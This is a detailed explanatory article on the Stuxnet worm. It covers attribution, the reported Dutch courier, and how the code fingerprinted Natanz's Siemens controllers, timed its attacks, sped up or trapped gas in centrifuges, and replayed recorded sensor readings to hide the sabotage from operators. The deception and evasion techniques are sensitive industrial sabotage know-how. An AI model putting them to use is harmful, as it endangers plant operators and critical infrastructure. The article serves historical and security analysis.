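# Stuxnet: malware that chose its target without orders and spread beyond it

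## The plant, the worm and the operation behind it

Stuxnet is a computer worm, a program that copies itself from computer to computer. Its makers built it to damage the centrifuges at Natanz, Iran's main uranium enrichment plant. An antivirus company in Belarus found it in 2010, and copies turned up on roughly 100,000 computers worldwide. Most experts attribute it to the United States and Israel, though neither government has acknowledged a role. The control network at Natanz had no connection to the internet, so nobody outside could direct the code once it was in. Its makers had to decide before releasing it which machinery it should attack and under what conditions.

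### Centrifuges and cascades

Natural uranium contains only about 0.7 percent uranium-235, the isotope that reactors and bombs need in higher concentration. To raise that share, a plant turns the uranium into a gas, uranium hexafluoride, and feeds it into a centrifuge, where a tall cylinder called the rotor spins at very high speed in a near vacuum. The heavier molecules crowd towards the wall and the lighter ones stay nearer the axis, so two slightly different streams of gas leave the machine. Because one centrifuge separates them very little, engineers link many into a cascade. The machines in each stage work in parallel, sending enriched gas on to the next stage and depleted gas back to the previous one. *To Kill a Centrifuge* (Langner, 2013), the fullest study of the plant and the code together, reports that a cascade at Natanz had 164 machines in 15 stages until 2012. Ralph Langner,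 who wrote it, is a German specialist in the security of industrial control systems.

The machine in those cascades, the IR-1, is based on a European design from around 1970 that A. Q. Khan, the head of Pakistan's enrichment programme, stole and later sold on. It is fragile. Its normal speed, 63,000 revolutions per minute, is above several critical speeds at which the rotor vibrates, and the rotor can break whenever it speeds up or slows down through one of them. The machine also tolerates very little pressure. Extra gas puts more load on the rotor wall, and at room temperature the gas turns solid at about 100 millibar, a tenth of atmospheric pressure.

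Iran never got the IR-1 centrifuge to run reliably. Langner estimated that it performed at best half as well as it could in theory. Iran compensated by building centrifuges faster than they broke and by using an unusual protection system. Three fast valves on each centrifuge could isolate it from its neighbours when it began to vibrate, so technicians could replace it while the cascade kept running. If too many centrifuges in one stage were isolated and pressure rose, an exhaust valve released the surplus gas. The system let Iran keep using an unreliable design, but it also made broken centrifuges routine at Natanz, which was useful to a saboteur.

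### Controllers, engineering computers and the air gap

Programmable logic controllers, small industrial computers that read sensors and switch equipment in real time, control the valves and motors in a plant of this kind. The controllers at Natanz came from the German company Siemens. A large model handled the valves and pressure sensors of up to six cascades, and a smaller one set the speed of the 164 motors in a single cascade. A controller has no screen or keyboard, so engineers write its program on an ordinary Windows machine, often a laptop, that runs the manufacturer's software. They then load the program onto the controller from this engineering computer.

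An intruder who controls the engineering computer can therefore change what a controller does. Because the control room displays get their readings from the controller, the intruder can also change what the operators see. *W32.Stuxnet Dossier* (Falliere, O Murchu and Chien, 2011), the main analysis by the American security company Symantec, describes Stuxnet's final goal as changing the code on the controllers and hiding the change from the people running the equipment. The part of the worm that did this was its payload, and other parts spread the worm.

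An air gap is the absence of any network connection between a protected system and the internet. It is a poor barrier against code because people carry laptops and USB sticks across it every working day. But it does prevent an attacker in another country from reading the pressure in a cascade, checking whether the code has reached the right controller, or ordering it to start or stop. In *Stuxnet 0.5*, a later Symantec study of the oldest known version, McDonald, O Murchu and colleagues explain that the worm's makers made it "autonomous" and gave it little remote control because it had to work on isolated networks. It could fetch new code, but that code could reach the plant only if somebody carried it in.

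### The versions

Analysts have recovered four versions. The dates below come from McDonald and colleagues. Command servers are the machines on the internet that the worm reported to and could receive updates from.

| Version | Date | What the date rests on | Attack it carried out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3 November 2005 | Registration of its command servers | Valves |
| 0.5 | 15 November 2007 | Upload of a sample to a public scanning service | Valves |
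| 1.001 | 22 June 2009 | Time stamp from when its makers compiled the code | Rotor speed |
| 1.100 | 1 March 2010 | Time stamp, as above | Rotor speed |
| 1.101 | 14 April 2010 | Time stamp, as above | Rotor speed |

The 2005 date is less solid than the 2007 one. It shows that someone was setting up the infrastructure by then, and perhaps no more than that. The time stamps inside version 0.5 mostly point to 2001, but McDonald and colleagues set them aside as unreliable. The 2007 date is when somebody, still unidentified, submitted a sample to VirusTotal, a website that checks suspicious files. No antivirus company understood what it was at the time, and Symantec described it only in 2013. Other versions existed, but nobody has recovered them, so the timeline has gaps of unknown length.

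The early valve attack trapped gas inside a cascade so that rising pressure would strain the rotors. The later speed attack was meant to break the rotors through overload and vibration. It drove them about a third above their normal speed and, on another occasion, slowed them almost to a standstill and brought them back up. Analysts differ on how much damage the valve attack was meant to do. McDonald and colleagues point out that the code waited for pressure to reach five times its normal level, at which the gas might solidify and wreck much of the equipment. Langner thinks the attackers more likely aimed to shorten the life of the centrifuges gradually, because the code closely monitored the pressure and the state of the machines, and a mass failure would have given the operation away. The code stopped waiting after about two hours even if the pressure had not risen that far, which fits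 Langner's reading better, although five times normal pressure would still be severe.

The speed attack, much the simpler of the two, came second. This surprised researchers, and Langner had at first assumed it was the earlier one. They can only infer why the makers went from a complicated, stealthy method to a cruder one. To McDonald and colleagues, the change suggests that version 0.5 had not fully met its goals. Langner suspects a change of personnel, in which a wider group took over that cared less about discovery. The code offers some support for his view. Version 0.5 shares part of its code base with the espionage malware Flame, while the later versions rest mainly on a different one. McDonald and colleagues take this as a sign that different developers were at work.

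### Olympic Games

The case that the United States and Israel were behind Stuxnet rests mainly on *Obama Order Sped Up Wave of Cyberattacks Against Iran* (Sanger, 2012), a *New York Times* article adapted from a book. It draws on 18 months of interviews with current and former American, European and Israeli officials, none of whom allowed their names to be used.

By their account the operation, code-named Olympic Games, began in 2006 under President George W. Bush. The CIA had been slipping faulty parts into Iran's supply chain for years, to little effect. General James Cartwright, who had set up a small cyber unit within US Strategic Command, joined intelligence officials in proposing a more ambitious plan, which would begin with a "beacon", a program that would map how the controllers at Natanz connected to the centrifuges and send the map back to the National Security Agency, the American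 signals intelligence service. This took months, after which the agency and its Israeli counterpart, Unit 8200, wrote the worm together. Israel brought technical skill and good intelligence on the plant, and the Americans also hoped that involving the Israelis would convince them that an air strike was unnecessary. President Barack Obama inherited the operation in 2009, approved its successive steps, and kept it going after the worm became public in the summer of 2010. His advisers blamed the exposure on a programming error.

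The officials also described how the makers tested the worm. When Libya gave up its nuclear weapons programme in 2003, it handed over centrifuges it had bought from Khan's network. These were P-1s, the Pakistani model that Iran had also bought, and they were stored at a weapons laboratory in Tennessee. The makers borrowed some for "destructive testing" and spread the work over several national laboratories so that even trusted staff would not guess its purpose. After several false starts the worm destroyed centrifuges, and towards the end of Bush's term the rubble of one lay on the conference table in the White House Situation Room.

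Langner argues from the code that there must have been tests of this kind, on a larger scale than Sanger's sources describe. Both attacks were too intricate to work untested, and an empty centrifuge responds differently from one full of gas, so the makers would have needed a working cascade running on real uranium hexafluoride. Langner knew Sanger's article, which had appeared a year before he wrote, but his argument from the physics does not depend on it. All of this testing concerned what the worm would do to a centrifuge, and Sanger's officials mention no comparable test of where it might spread.

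The officials' story is detailed, comes from several people, and broadly agrees with what analysts found in the code, but it is less reliable on technical points. Sanger writes that centrifuges were "spinning out of control" in 2008, after tests that sped the machines up and slowed them down. Yet the earliest speed variant anyone has recovered dates from June 2009, and the one version known from before then attacked valves. Sanger also writes that the code recorded normal operations and sent reassuring signals to the control room during an attack, but Langner found that recording and playback only in the valve attack. An earlier speed variant may have existed and been lost, but it is at least as likely that the officials or Sanger confused two different attacks. The officials also told Sanger that Flame was not part of Olympic Games. A year later, Symantec found code that Flame shares with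 version 0.5 of Stuxnet, which does not prove that they belonged to the same operation but gives some reason to doubt the denial. The officials also had an interest in the story they told, and Langner thought their readiness to talk looked rather like taking credit.

Neither government has confirmed any of this. At the time of Sanger's article, the United States had only recently admitted to developing cyberweapons and had never admitted to using one. Michael Hayden, a former director of the CIA, said on the record that it was the first major cyberattack to cause physical destruction and that "somebody crossed the Rubicon", but he would not describe what he knew. Iran International's *New Revelations Shed More Light On Sabotage Of Iran Nuclear Program*, an article on the Dutch reporting of January 2024, notes that the United States and Israel had still not acknowledged a part in the attack.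 In July 2025 the US Congress held a public hearing on Stuxnet, recorded in the House Committee on Homeland Security's *Fully Operational* (2025). The trade news site CyberScoop, announcing the hearing, still attributed the operation to the two governments "according to independent reports". The attribution is very probably right, but it rests on journalism and inference, with no official document or named participant to support it.

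### Who carried the code in

Since the plant had an air gap, someone had to bring the worm across it. Officials told Sanger that engineers and maintenance workers were involved, some as spies and some unwittingly, and that the first variants travelled on USB sticks. The Dutch newspaper *de Volkskrant* has since tried to identify one of these people, and its answer has changed. In 2019 it reported that an agent of the AIVD, the Dutch general intelligence service, had got into Natanz and released the worm, according to NL Times' *Netherlands played crucial role in sabotaging Iran's nuclear program* (2019). The Dutch trade magazine Computable, drawing on the same investigation, added that the agent was an Iranian engineer who posed as a mechanic for a front company and brought in a USB stick in September 2007.

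Five years later the paper instead named a Dutch engineer, Erik van Sabben. He did business in Iran, had an Iranian wife and had worked for the AIVD since 2005, according to DutchNews.nl's *Dutch engineer carried out Iranian nuclear sabotage* (2024). The paper had spoken to dozens of people, 19 of them from the Dutch intelligence services. According to Curaçao Chronicle's *Dutch man sabotaged Iranian nuclear program without Dutch government's knowledge*, the worm was probably in a water pump that Van Sabben installed at the plant, and it is unclear whether he knew. On this account, the Dutch services knew that they were helping to sabotage the nuclear programme but not that their agent was bringing in Stuxnet.

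Much of this account is uncertain. The two summaries differ on the year (2007 or 2008) and on whether Van Sabben died two years or two weeks after the sabotage. The pump is also doubtful. SecurityWeek's *Dutch Engineer Used Water Pump to Get Billion-Dollar Stuxnet Malware Into Iranian* quotes Langner's objection that "a water pump cannot carry a copy of Stuxnet". Hayden talked to the newspaper but would not confirm the method, which is still classified.

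The Dutch government has neither confirmed nor denied the story. In a written reply to parliament, Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van het lid Van Nispen (SP)* (2024), the interior minister cited the legal duty of secrecy and declined to discuss the "alleged involvement" of the Netherlands. A companion reply, Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van het lid Sneller (D66)* (2024), adds that the government never responds to such publications, whether they are right or wrong. Wouter Scherpenisse, a cybersecurity researcher interviewed in Erasmus School of Law's *The Stuxnet Operation*, concluded that active Dutch participation "cannot be stated with certainty".

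An older report makes a Dutch role more credible. Lewis (2008), in *Sabotage! Dutch-style*, quoted another Dutch newspaper, *De Telegraaf*, on an AIVD operation to infiltrate and sabotage Iran's arms industry, from which the service had just recalled an agent. That was almost two years before anyone had heard of Stuxnet, so publicity about the worm cannot have influenced the report. But it describes deliveries of missile and launcher parts, and it does not place anyone at Natanz. A Dutch role in getting the code into the plant is therefore plausible. It has many sources, but all are anonymous and one newspaper reached nearly all of them. The identity of the courier is less certain, and the method is unknown.

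If the dates are roughly right, the agent brought in version 0.5 or a related version that has not been found. That would fit the design of version 0.5, which could spread only through the project files of Siemens' engineering software, so someone had to bring an infected file to the right computer. The 2009 and 2010 versions could spread much more freely on their own. Langner infers that by then the attackers may have lost their direct access and had to rely on contractors who unknowingly carried infected laptops and USB sticks into the plant.

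### Four bodies of evidence

Outsiders know about Stuxnet from its code, the infection logs, the inspectors' counts and the officials' accounts. The code is the best evidence of its makers' intentions, because anyone with a copy can work out what it would do under given conditions and what its makers must have known about the plant. But the code cannot show whether those conditions ever occurred at Natanz, and there is no public information on how many controllers Stuxnet infected there.

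Symantec found that each time the worm infected a computer, it stored the time and some details of the system inside itself. McCaney (2011) reported in *Symatec Report Shows Stuxnet Worm Targeted 5 Iranian Facilites* that the company could use the copies it collected to trace 12,000 infections back to five organisations in Iran between June 2009 and May 2010. These logs show the route from one Windows computer to the next, but only for the copies that reached Symantec, and they don't record damage to machinery. Langner (2011) found the analysis plausible but could not check it without the underlying data.

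Evidence of physical effects comes from the International Atomic Energy Agency, the United Nations' nuclear watchdog, whose inspectors visited Natanz regularly and reported how many centrifuges were installed and running. A drop in those numbers shows that machines went out of service and roughly when, but not why. The IR-1 centrifuge was so unreliable that there were always other possible reasons, and Langner concedes that the trouble visible in the 2009 reports could in theory have had a completely different cause.

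Almost all the evidence about who approved the operation, what they hoped for and what they feared when the worm got out comes from officials who were bound to secrecy and describing their own work. Their claims about how the worm operated can be checked against its code, which has already cast doubt on their version of 2008. There is no similar way to check what presidents and advisers said to one another in the Situation Room.

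## How the code recognised its target and chose when to attack

Because nobody could order the code to strike once it was inside the plant, its makers gave it a list of equipment and operating conditions to check, known as the target fingerprint. If any condition was not met, the code could keep spreading but left the machinery alone. On an ordinary office computer, the check failed at once because there was no Siemens controller to examine. Langner (2011), in *How to Hijack a Controller*, called the selection "a marksmen's job". The speed attack and the valve attack each had its own fingerprint, for a different model of controller.

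### The equipment check

Stuxnet replaced the file that Siemens' engineering software uses to communicate with controllers, so it could read the configuration of any controller the software opened. Symantec found that a routine on the infected Windows computer rechecked the configuration every 15 minutes. For the speed attack, the controller had to be a 315-2, the smaller of the two Siemens models at Natanz. It also needed a specific communications module for Profibus, an industrial network that links controllers to motors, valves and instruments. Its configuration had to list at least 33 frequency converters from two specific makers.

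A frequency converter, or drive, is a power supply that sets the speed of an electric motor by changing the frequency of the current. Stuxnet looked for two types, one from Vacon in Finland and the other from Fararo Paya in Tehran. The Profibus trade body assigns each type of device on the network an identification number, and the code counted how often the numbers for these two drives appeared. It loaded one attack sequence onto the controller if Vacon drives were more numerous, and another if Fararo Paya drives were. The two sequences do the same job, but for drives with slightly different message formats. Analysts decoded the Vacon sequence more fully, and the speeds usually quoted for Stuxnet come from it.

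Thirty-three drives is a low threshold. According to Langner, every centrifuge had its own drive, so a fifth of a cascade would have been enough to meet it. The makers may have picked 33 to rule out small installations, since a single communications module can serve only 31 drives. Other parts of the code fit a full cascade more closely. The code could handle six modules, or 186 drives, while five modules would have held only 155, too few for a full cascade. The controller's documentation recommended no more than four of these modules, so the makers probably knew that the plant had exceeded the recommendation.

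### Thirteen days of normal running

Stuxnet loaded its attack code onto a controller that passed the check, but the attack did not begin immediately. Once loaded, the code could run on the controller even if somebody unplugged the engineering computer. The makers wrote it as a state machine, a program that is always in one of a few numbered states and moves to another only when a specified event occurs.

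The code started in state 1, where it read the drives' messages reporting their output frequency and counted the readings between 807 and 1,210 hertz (Hz, cycles per second). Once it had counted enough, it moved to state 2 and waited two hours. In states 3 and 4 it suspended the controller's own program and sent commands to the drives. In state 5 it cleared the stored values, then returned to state 1. If something went wrong, usually because the controller took more than 13 seconds to run its program once, the code went to state 0 and started a five-hour timer.

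The length of state 1 follows from two numbers in the code. A counter began at 1,187,136 and had to reach 2,299,104. Once a minute the code added the qualifying readings, up to a limit of 60. At that limit the wait comes to:

2,299,104 − 1,187,136 = 1,111,968 readings

1,111,968 ÷ 60 = 18,532.8 minutes, or about 12.9 days

Symantec prints 12.8 days, apparently because it dropped the later digits instead of rounding. After an attack the counter went back to zero, so the next wait was about twice as long:

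2,299,104 ÷ 60 = 38,318.4 minutes, or about 26.6 days

The starting value thus shortened the wait before the first attack by almost 14 days. State 2 added two hours to the wait in every cycle.

Both figures are minimum waits. Six modules of 31 drives could have produced 186 readings a minute, which suggests that each drive counted once a minute, so 60 drives at normal speed were enough to keep the counter rising at its maximum rate. A cascade with half its centrifuges out of service would have reached the total as fast as a complete one. With only 33 drives running, the first wait would have been about 23 days. The makers set how much normal operation had to come before the attack, but they could not have known the date it would begin.

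The frequency window runs from 20 percent below to 20 percent above 1,008.5 Hz. *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* (Albright, Brannan and Walrond, 2010) cites an official close to the International Atomic Energy Agency who said that Iran often ran its centrifuges at 1,007 Hz. Their nominal frequency was 1,064 or 1,065 Hz, but Iran ran them slower to reduce breakages. If the match is not a coincidence, Stuxnet's makers centred the window on the speed that Iran actually used, which they could not have taken from the stolen design.

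Langner stressed in 2011 that the code monitored the process for a long time before attacking. Two weeks of high-speed running suggest that the equipment is in production and not on a test bench. The delay also put time between the attack and the visit of whoever plugged in the infected laptop, which would have made the cause harder to trace. But the count could not show whether the machines contained any uranium. Centrifuges usually keep spinning under vacuum when no gas is flowing, as Albright and colleagues note, and the drives would have reported much the same frequencies. The speed attack could therefore have started on an empty cascade.

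### The commands to the drives

An IR-1 rotor turns once per cycle of the current, so its speed in revolutions per minute is the frequency in hertz multiplied by 60. The wall speeds below for 1,007, 1,064 and 1,410 Hz come from Albright and colleagues, and the others are scaled from these in proportion to frequency.

| Drive frequency | Rotor speed | Speed of the rotor wall | Role in the attack |
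|---|---|---|---|
| 2 Hz | 120 rpm | Under 1 m/s | Lowest speed commanded |
| 807 Hz | 48,420 rpm | 253 m/s | Bottom of the window |
| 1,007 Hz | 60,420 rpm | 316 m/s | Reported usual speed at Natanz |
| 1,064 Hz | 63,840 rpm | 334 m/s | Nominal speed, commanded after the slowdown |
| 1,210 Hz | 72,600 rpm | 380 m/s | Top of the window |
| 1,410 Hz | 84,600 rpm | 443 m/s | Highest speed commanded |

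The first attack set the drives' maximum frequency to 1,410 Hz and ordered them to run at that maximum for 15 minutes. The controller's own program then took over again. After another 26.6-day wait, the second attack slowed the drives by commanding 2 Hz and then 1,064 Hz, over about 50 minutes. The two attacks kept alternating for as long as the code stayed on the controller.

The load on a spinning rotor grows with the square of its speed, so going from 1,064 to 1,410 Hz would increase the load by about three quarters. Albright and colleagues put the aluminium rotor's limit at a wall speed of 440 to 450 metres per second, so it would probably break apart at 1,410 Hz.

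The rotors may never have reached the top speed the code commanded. It told the Vacon drives to speed up by 0.3525 Hz per second, which adds about 317 Hz in 15 minutes. A rotor starting at 1,007 Hz would reach 1,324 Hz, and one starting at 1,064 Hz would reach 1,381 Hz. Albright and colleagues point out that this could still break a rotor, because it might pass through a resonance on the way up. They estimate that the rotors may have slowed by less than 200 Hz before the slowdown attack ended. Langner describes that attack as bringing the centrifuges practically to a stop, although he too thought that the drives would slow them gradually. The code certainly commanded 2 Hz, but it is doubtful that the rotors slowed to that speed.

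The code also switched off the warnings and safety limits in the drives. It did not touch the separate system that isolates vibrating centrifuges, and Symantec told Albright and colleagues that it had found nothing in the code that would stop the plant from emptying its centrifuges of gas in an emergency. The code ended the speed-up after 15 minutes without checking how many rotors in the cascade had broken.

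### One controller sets off the others

Symantec found a second routine on the infected Windows computer that checked each 315 controller on the same network every five minutes. When one controller had begun its attack, the routine set a flag in the memory of the others, which made them skip the rest of their wait and go straight to state 3. According to Langner, such a group of controllers covered up to six cascades, or 984 centrifuges.

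Every controller in the group still had to pass the equipment check, because only those already carrying the attack code had a flag to set. But the 13 days of normal running applied to the group as a whole, so a controller that had received the code only days earlier could attack once another had completed the count. This step also depended on a Windows computer that stayed connected to the controllers. Without one, each controller would have relied on its own count.

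Attacking six cascades at once gives staff no chance to learn from one failure before the next. But Langner saw a drawback, because anyone in the hall without ear protection should have been able to hear almost a thousand centrifuges changing speed together.

### Reading the plant's labels

Version 0.5, which carried the valve attack, looked for the larger Siemens controller, the 417. It then identified the plant by the names engineers had given its valves and sensors. McDonald and colleagues give the example PV-A21-8-160, a valve at centrifuge 160 of cascade 8 in module A21. A module is a section of the plant with 18 cascades. The code accepted only module names from A21 to A28, and published descriptions of Natanz mention A24, A26 and A28.

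The labels also had to describe the right kind of cascade. They had to list 163 or 164 centrifuge valves, between 2 and 25 auxiliary valves controlling the gas for a stage or the whole cascade, and between 3 and 30 pressure sensors for the stages. If a label gave a stage number, the code checked the centrifuge's number against a built-in table of how many centrifuges each of the 15 stages could have. The code could read three numbering schemes. One used a letter from A to D and a number from 1 to 43, which matches Langner's description of cascades laid out in four lines and 43 columns. The makers evidently knew the layout very well but may have been unsure how the engineers had labelled it.

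Each time an engineer loaded a program onto the controller, the code rechecked the labels to confirm that the configuration still matched. This protected the attack against small changes in the plant, but not large ones. Iran later changed the number of centrifuges and stages in its cascades, and Langner judged that this alone would have made the valve attack useless.

Once the code was on the controller, it waited for enrichment to settle into a steady state, which could take about 30 days. All the following had to be true:

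- The auxiliary valves had not changed position over 300 successive readings.
- Every cascade had either been operating for at least three days or was shut down.
- One cascade had been operating for more than 35 days, or all of them together for more than 297 days.
- Between three and seven of the first 21 auxiliary valves had opened within the past two days.
- Most of the pressure readings linked to those valves were in the expected range.

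The 297-day alternative in this list could never have made a difference. Symantec's earlier analysis describes the code as watching six groups of 164 devices, and six cascades cannot total 297 days unless at least one has passed 35 days. Whoever wrote such careful code either left in a rule that did nothing or wrote it for more cascades.

These conditions tie the attack to uranium enrichment much more closely than the speed attack's single frequency window does, because they concern how gas moves through a cascade. Idle centrifuges could not have met them for long.

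### The replayed readings

Before it closed any valves, the code recorded the sensor signals for 21 seconds, one snapshot per second. During the attack, it fed this recording of normal operation to the controller's own program in a loop. The program kept running and checking for alarms, but it was checking the recorded signals, which also appeared on the control room displays. The program's commands to the valves had no effect.

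Many accounts of Stuxnet attribute this trick to the speed attack. Langner, whose team discovered the recording in 2010, called this the most common technical misconception about the worm. The speed attack halted the controller's program. Nothing then updated the memory that the displays read, so the last normal speed would have stayed on the screen. This was good enough for rotor speed, which hardly varies in normal operation. Pressure does vary, and an unchanged reading for two hours might have made someone suspicious.

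Symantec, however, reported that the code did record the drives' normal frequencies and played them back to the display software during the speed attack, through the replaced file on the Windows computer. In his later correction, Langner explained why the controller did not need a recording, but he was writing about the controller and Symantec about the Windows side, so the disagreement remains partly open. In both accounts, an operator would have seen a steady, normal speed.

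Halting the program was the riskier method. The halt could last 50 minutes, and Langner thought that experienced engineers would have noticed it sooner or later, for example by using the diagnostic functions of the engineering software. Halting the program also suspended a routine that the controller normally runs every tenth of a second. Symantec suggests that if this routine contained the plant's emergency shutdown, operators who noticed the halt would have been unable to stop the machines safely.

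### How a valve attack ended

The attack isolated 110 of the 164 centrifuges in each cascade by closing the three valves on each one. It isolated every centrifuge in the first two and last two stages, where gas leaves the cascade, and most of those in between. It left all 24 centrifuges in stage 10 open because fresh gas enters there, so gas kept arriving but had almost no way out.

The code then monitored the cascade until one of several limits was reached. These included the fivefold rise in pressure, measured near the feed stage, and 46 minutes passing since an auxiliary valve had moved from its recorded position. The longest time limit was two hours and three minutes. The code then opened nearly all the auxiliary valves for about three minutes, blocked further changes for seven minutes, and returned to waiting. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Basic Attack Strategy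 of Stuxnet 0.5 rev. 1* (2013) suggests that opening these valves emptied the cascade into a cooled tank, as in an emergency shutdown.

Langner took this close monitoring as a sign of restraint. He thought the code most likely monitored vibration sensors and stopped the attack when the centrifuges were in danger. But the conditions McDonald and colleagues list concern pressure, valve positions and elapsed time, not vibration.

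The pressure limit is hard to reconcile with a very cautious attack. The Institute for Science and International Security estimates that the gas at the rotor wall is normally at 20 to 30 torr (atmospheric pressure is 760 torr) and turns solid at about 130 torr at 27°C. The limit was five times the normal pressure, or 100 to 150 torr. Langner's own figure for solidification at room temperature is lower still, at 100 millibar, or about 75 torr. A run that reached the limit would therefore have brought the gas close to solidifying or past that point. The institute calculated that such a run could break up to 30 centrifuges per cascade, or all 54 that remained open if the outlets were closed too. The code could end a run early, but only the time limits could be relied on to do so before the gas began to solidify, and nobody outside the operation knows how fast the pressure rose.

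### What the makers fixed and what the code settled on site

Neither attack needed a person's approval at any step. The makers had chosen the kind of plant, the machinery to damage, the method and every threshold before they released the code. They could not choose in advance which individual controllers would meet the conditions, or when, because that depended on where people carried the code and how Iran ran its plant.

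In the speed attack the code decided little else. It picked the sequence that suited the drives, and worked out whether they were reporting in hertz or tenths of a hertz by treating any value above 1,210 as tenths. It also noted which way each motor was turning and kept that direction when it sent its own commands. Any industrial program might make such adjustments to local equipment. Stuxnet's makers had already set the speeds and durations, and only errors in the controller could alter them during an attack.

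Version 0.5 left more of the choice to the code. After reading the labels, it rated each cascade by its devices and their arrangement, then selected the six with the highest ratings. The makers wrote the scoring rule but need not have known which cascades would score highest. The Institute for Science and International Security found it unclear why the code selected six cascades out of 18, and suggested that damage to a third of a module would arouse less suspicion. The explanation may be more ordinary, since a 417 controller at Natanz handled up to six cascades.

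Within each stage, the code picked a centrifuge at random, then closed the valves on it and the next ones in order until it had isolated the required number. The makers had set how many centrifuges to isolate, such as 13 of the 16 in stage 8, but not which ones. A random starting point spreads the strain over different machines from one attack to the next, and it would also have made the failures look more like the IR-1's usual ones.

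The end time of a run was also not fixed in advance, because it depended on readings taken during the attack. This was the only point at which either attack responded to its own effects on the gas. The later speed attack ran for a fixed duration instead, which made it easier to predict once it had started, but it did not monitor those effects.

### Could another plant have matched?

The valve attack was very unlikely to start at the wrong plant. Another plant would have needed Siemens 417 controllers, module names from A21 to A28, cascades of 164 devices and gas that behaved like the gas in an enrichment cascade. Pakistan used a similar cascade layout, according to Langner, but built its plants before this control equipment existed. Even a hidden Iranian plant would have needed the same labelling system.

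The speed attack's fingerprint was much looser, with no place name, plant label or test for uranium. The Siemens controller it looked for was common, and companies use frequency converters in water systems, ventilation and gas pipelines. The code excluded other plants mainly by requiring the converters to run between 807 and 1,210 Hz. When Symantec announced this requirement in November 2010, it wrote that only a limited number of applications run at such speeds and that a conveyor belt in a packaging plant was an unlikely target. It also admitted that its researchers were not experts in industrial control and asked readers what else might use these frequencies.

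Albright and Stricker (2010) point out in *Stuxnet Worm Targets Automated Systems for Frequency Converters* that drives of this type also power turbomolecular pumps, which use fast-spinning rotors to produce a high vacuum and have many uses in high-technology industry. Drives with a range of 600 to 2,000 Hz are export-controlled because they are used in enrichment. The controls make these drives rarer but do not prevent ordinary factories from owning them.

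Suppose a factory runs 62 vacuum pumps at 1,000 Hz on Vacon drives, 31 on each of two networks, and a single 315-2 controller with the right communications modules manages them all. A contractor connects an infected laptop. The controller and module models match, and the 62 drives are well above the threshold of 33, so the code loads the Vacon sequence and starts counting. Because 60 readings a minute are enough for the count to run at full speed, it takes 12.9 days, as it would at Natanz. Two hours later the code suspends the factory's control program and sets the pumps' target speed to 84,600 revolutions per minute. At the rate programmed for Vacon drives, they go from 60,000 to about 79,000 in 15 minutes. Whether they survive depends on how much margin their designers allowed. The factory's displays probably show nothing unusual, and after another 26.6 days the code sets the pumps to slow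 to 2 Hz.

Nothing in the code would have stopped this, but there was only a small chance that a factory had this exact combination of equipment. The best evidence on that chance comes from Vacon, one of the two drive makers. Five days after Symantec had named them, Environmental Protection's *Vacon* (2010) carried a statement from the company that its experts had not found "a single potential case" in which all the conditions would be met. Vacon was well placed to know how its customers used its drives, but it had an obvious interest in reassuring them, had investigated only briefly, and could not speak for Fararo Paya's customers. The statement makes a false match look very unlikely but does not rule one out.

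The fingerprint could also miss its real target. Albright and colleagues could not confirm that Natanz used either make of drive. The inspectors did not know which ones were installed, and Iran had bought drives from several foreign suppliers, including German and Turkish companies. A cascade running on another make of drive would have been safe from the speed attack, however many centrifuges it had. Stuxnet's developers specified two makers as well as a speed, which lowered the risk to other industries, and accepted that they might miss part of the plant. To make that choice, they must have had good information about what Iran had bought.

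Besides the risk of matching the conditions for the speed attack, an unrelated plant faced a risk from the valve attack, which the 2009 and 2010 versions still contained in incomplete form. Symantec found that this attack could not run because the code lacked a function to create a block of data it needed. Langner's consultancy, the Langner Group, disputed this in 2011 and suggested that the missing block might belong to the plant's own program. Version 0.5 later supported Symantec's finding, because it builds that block from the plant's labels. By 2013, Langner also described the valve attack in the 2009 and 2010 versions as no longer active.

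But when an engineer wrote certain configuration data to a 417 controller, the leftover code could still change three bytes in the block with that number, without first checking what kind of plant it was in. Normally no such block would exist. If a customer's program used the same number for its own block, the change could have disrupted whatever the controller was running, and power stations use the 417 to control turbines. Symantec raised this as a possibility but reported no case of it.

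## What its makers could still see, change or stop

Stuxnet's makers fixed its target and method in advance, but they could still receive reports from copies on internet-connected computers and send those copies new code. The most important computers at Natanz had no internet connection, so the makers' contact with the worm was weakest where the attack took place.

### What infected computers reported

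The 2009 and 2010 versions used two command servers, in Malaysia and Denmark, with domain names that suggested football websites. Once installed, a copy tested its internet connection by trying to reach two Microsoft sites. If that worked, it sent one of the servers a short message as an ordinary web request, which company firewalls tend to let through.

Symantec decoded the message, which gave the infected computer's name and network addresses, the company network or workgroup it belonged to, its version of Windows, and whether it had Siemens' engineering or display software. The message could also include the location of a Siemens project file. The makers could often work out from this whose computer they had infected and whether an engineer used it. Langner thinks they would also have learned from these reports about the contractors working at Natanz, those contractors' other clients,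 and perhaps nuclear sites that Iran was hiding.

As far as anyone can tell, the reports contained nothing about centrifuges. Symantec could not identify every field, but none that it identified showed whether the worm had reached a controller, how far the 13-day count had got, or whether an attack had begun. The Americans needed other sources to learn about the effects. Sanger mentions intercepts, which showed that the Iranians could not explain the failures, and images from the inspectors' cameras at Natanz.

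Version 0.5 used four servers, in the United States, Canada, France and Thailand. Their websites showed visitors the home page of an invented internet advertising agency. The worm notified a server that it had infected a computer, then checked for an update. McDonald and colleagues found that the worm would stop contacting the servers after 11 January 2009 but keep spreading until 4 July. The makers thus planned for copies to spread for almost six months without reporting back or fetching updates from the internet, and nobody has explained why.

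### Sending new code

A server could answer a report with a complete Windows program, which the copy would then run. The makers could have used this to install any software on an infected computer, including a newer version of the worm. They could also have given copies the addresses of new servers. By early 2011 Symantec had detected no additional programs being sent and had found no copies with new server addresses.

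Symantec began monitoring the traffic on 20 July 2010, once the addresses no longer led to the makers' servers, so it could not have seen what the makers sent before then. But the infection logs suggest that the makers relied little on the servers for updates. Both 2010 versions started from fresh infections at organisations in Iran, and at one of these the makers apparently infected the same computer in June 2009 and again in April 2010. They would have had less reason to infect it again if the older copy could have downloaded the new version.

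### How copies updated one another

Every infected computer ran a service that other copies of Stuxnet on the same local network could contact. When one copy contacted another, it checked the other's version number. If the other was newer, the first copy downloaded and installed that version. If the other was older, the first copy sent over its own. A single new copy could therefore replace all the old ones on a network, even if none of the computers had internet access.

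Project files did the same for computers not on any network. When an engineer opened an infected project on a computer that already had the worm, the worm compared the two versions and ran the one in the project if it was newer. Version 0.5 could also pass updates between computers on a local network, by a different method. McDonald and colleagues point out that one infected USB stick would have been enough to update every infected machine on an isolated network.

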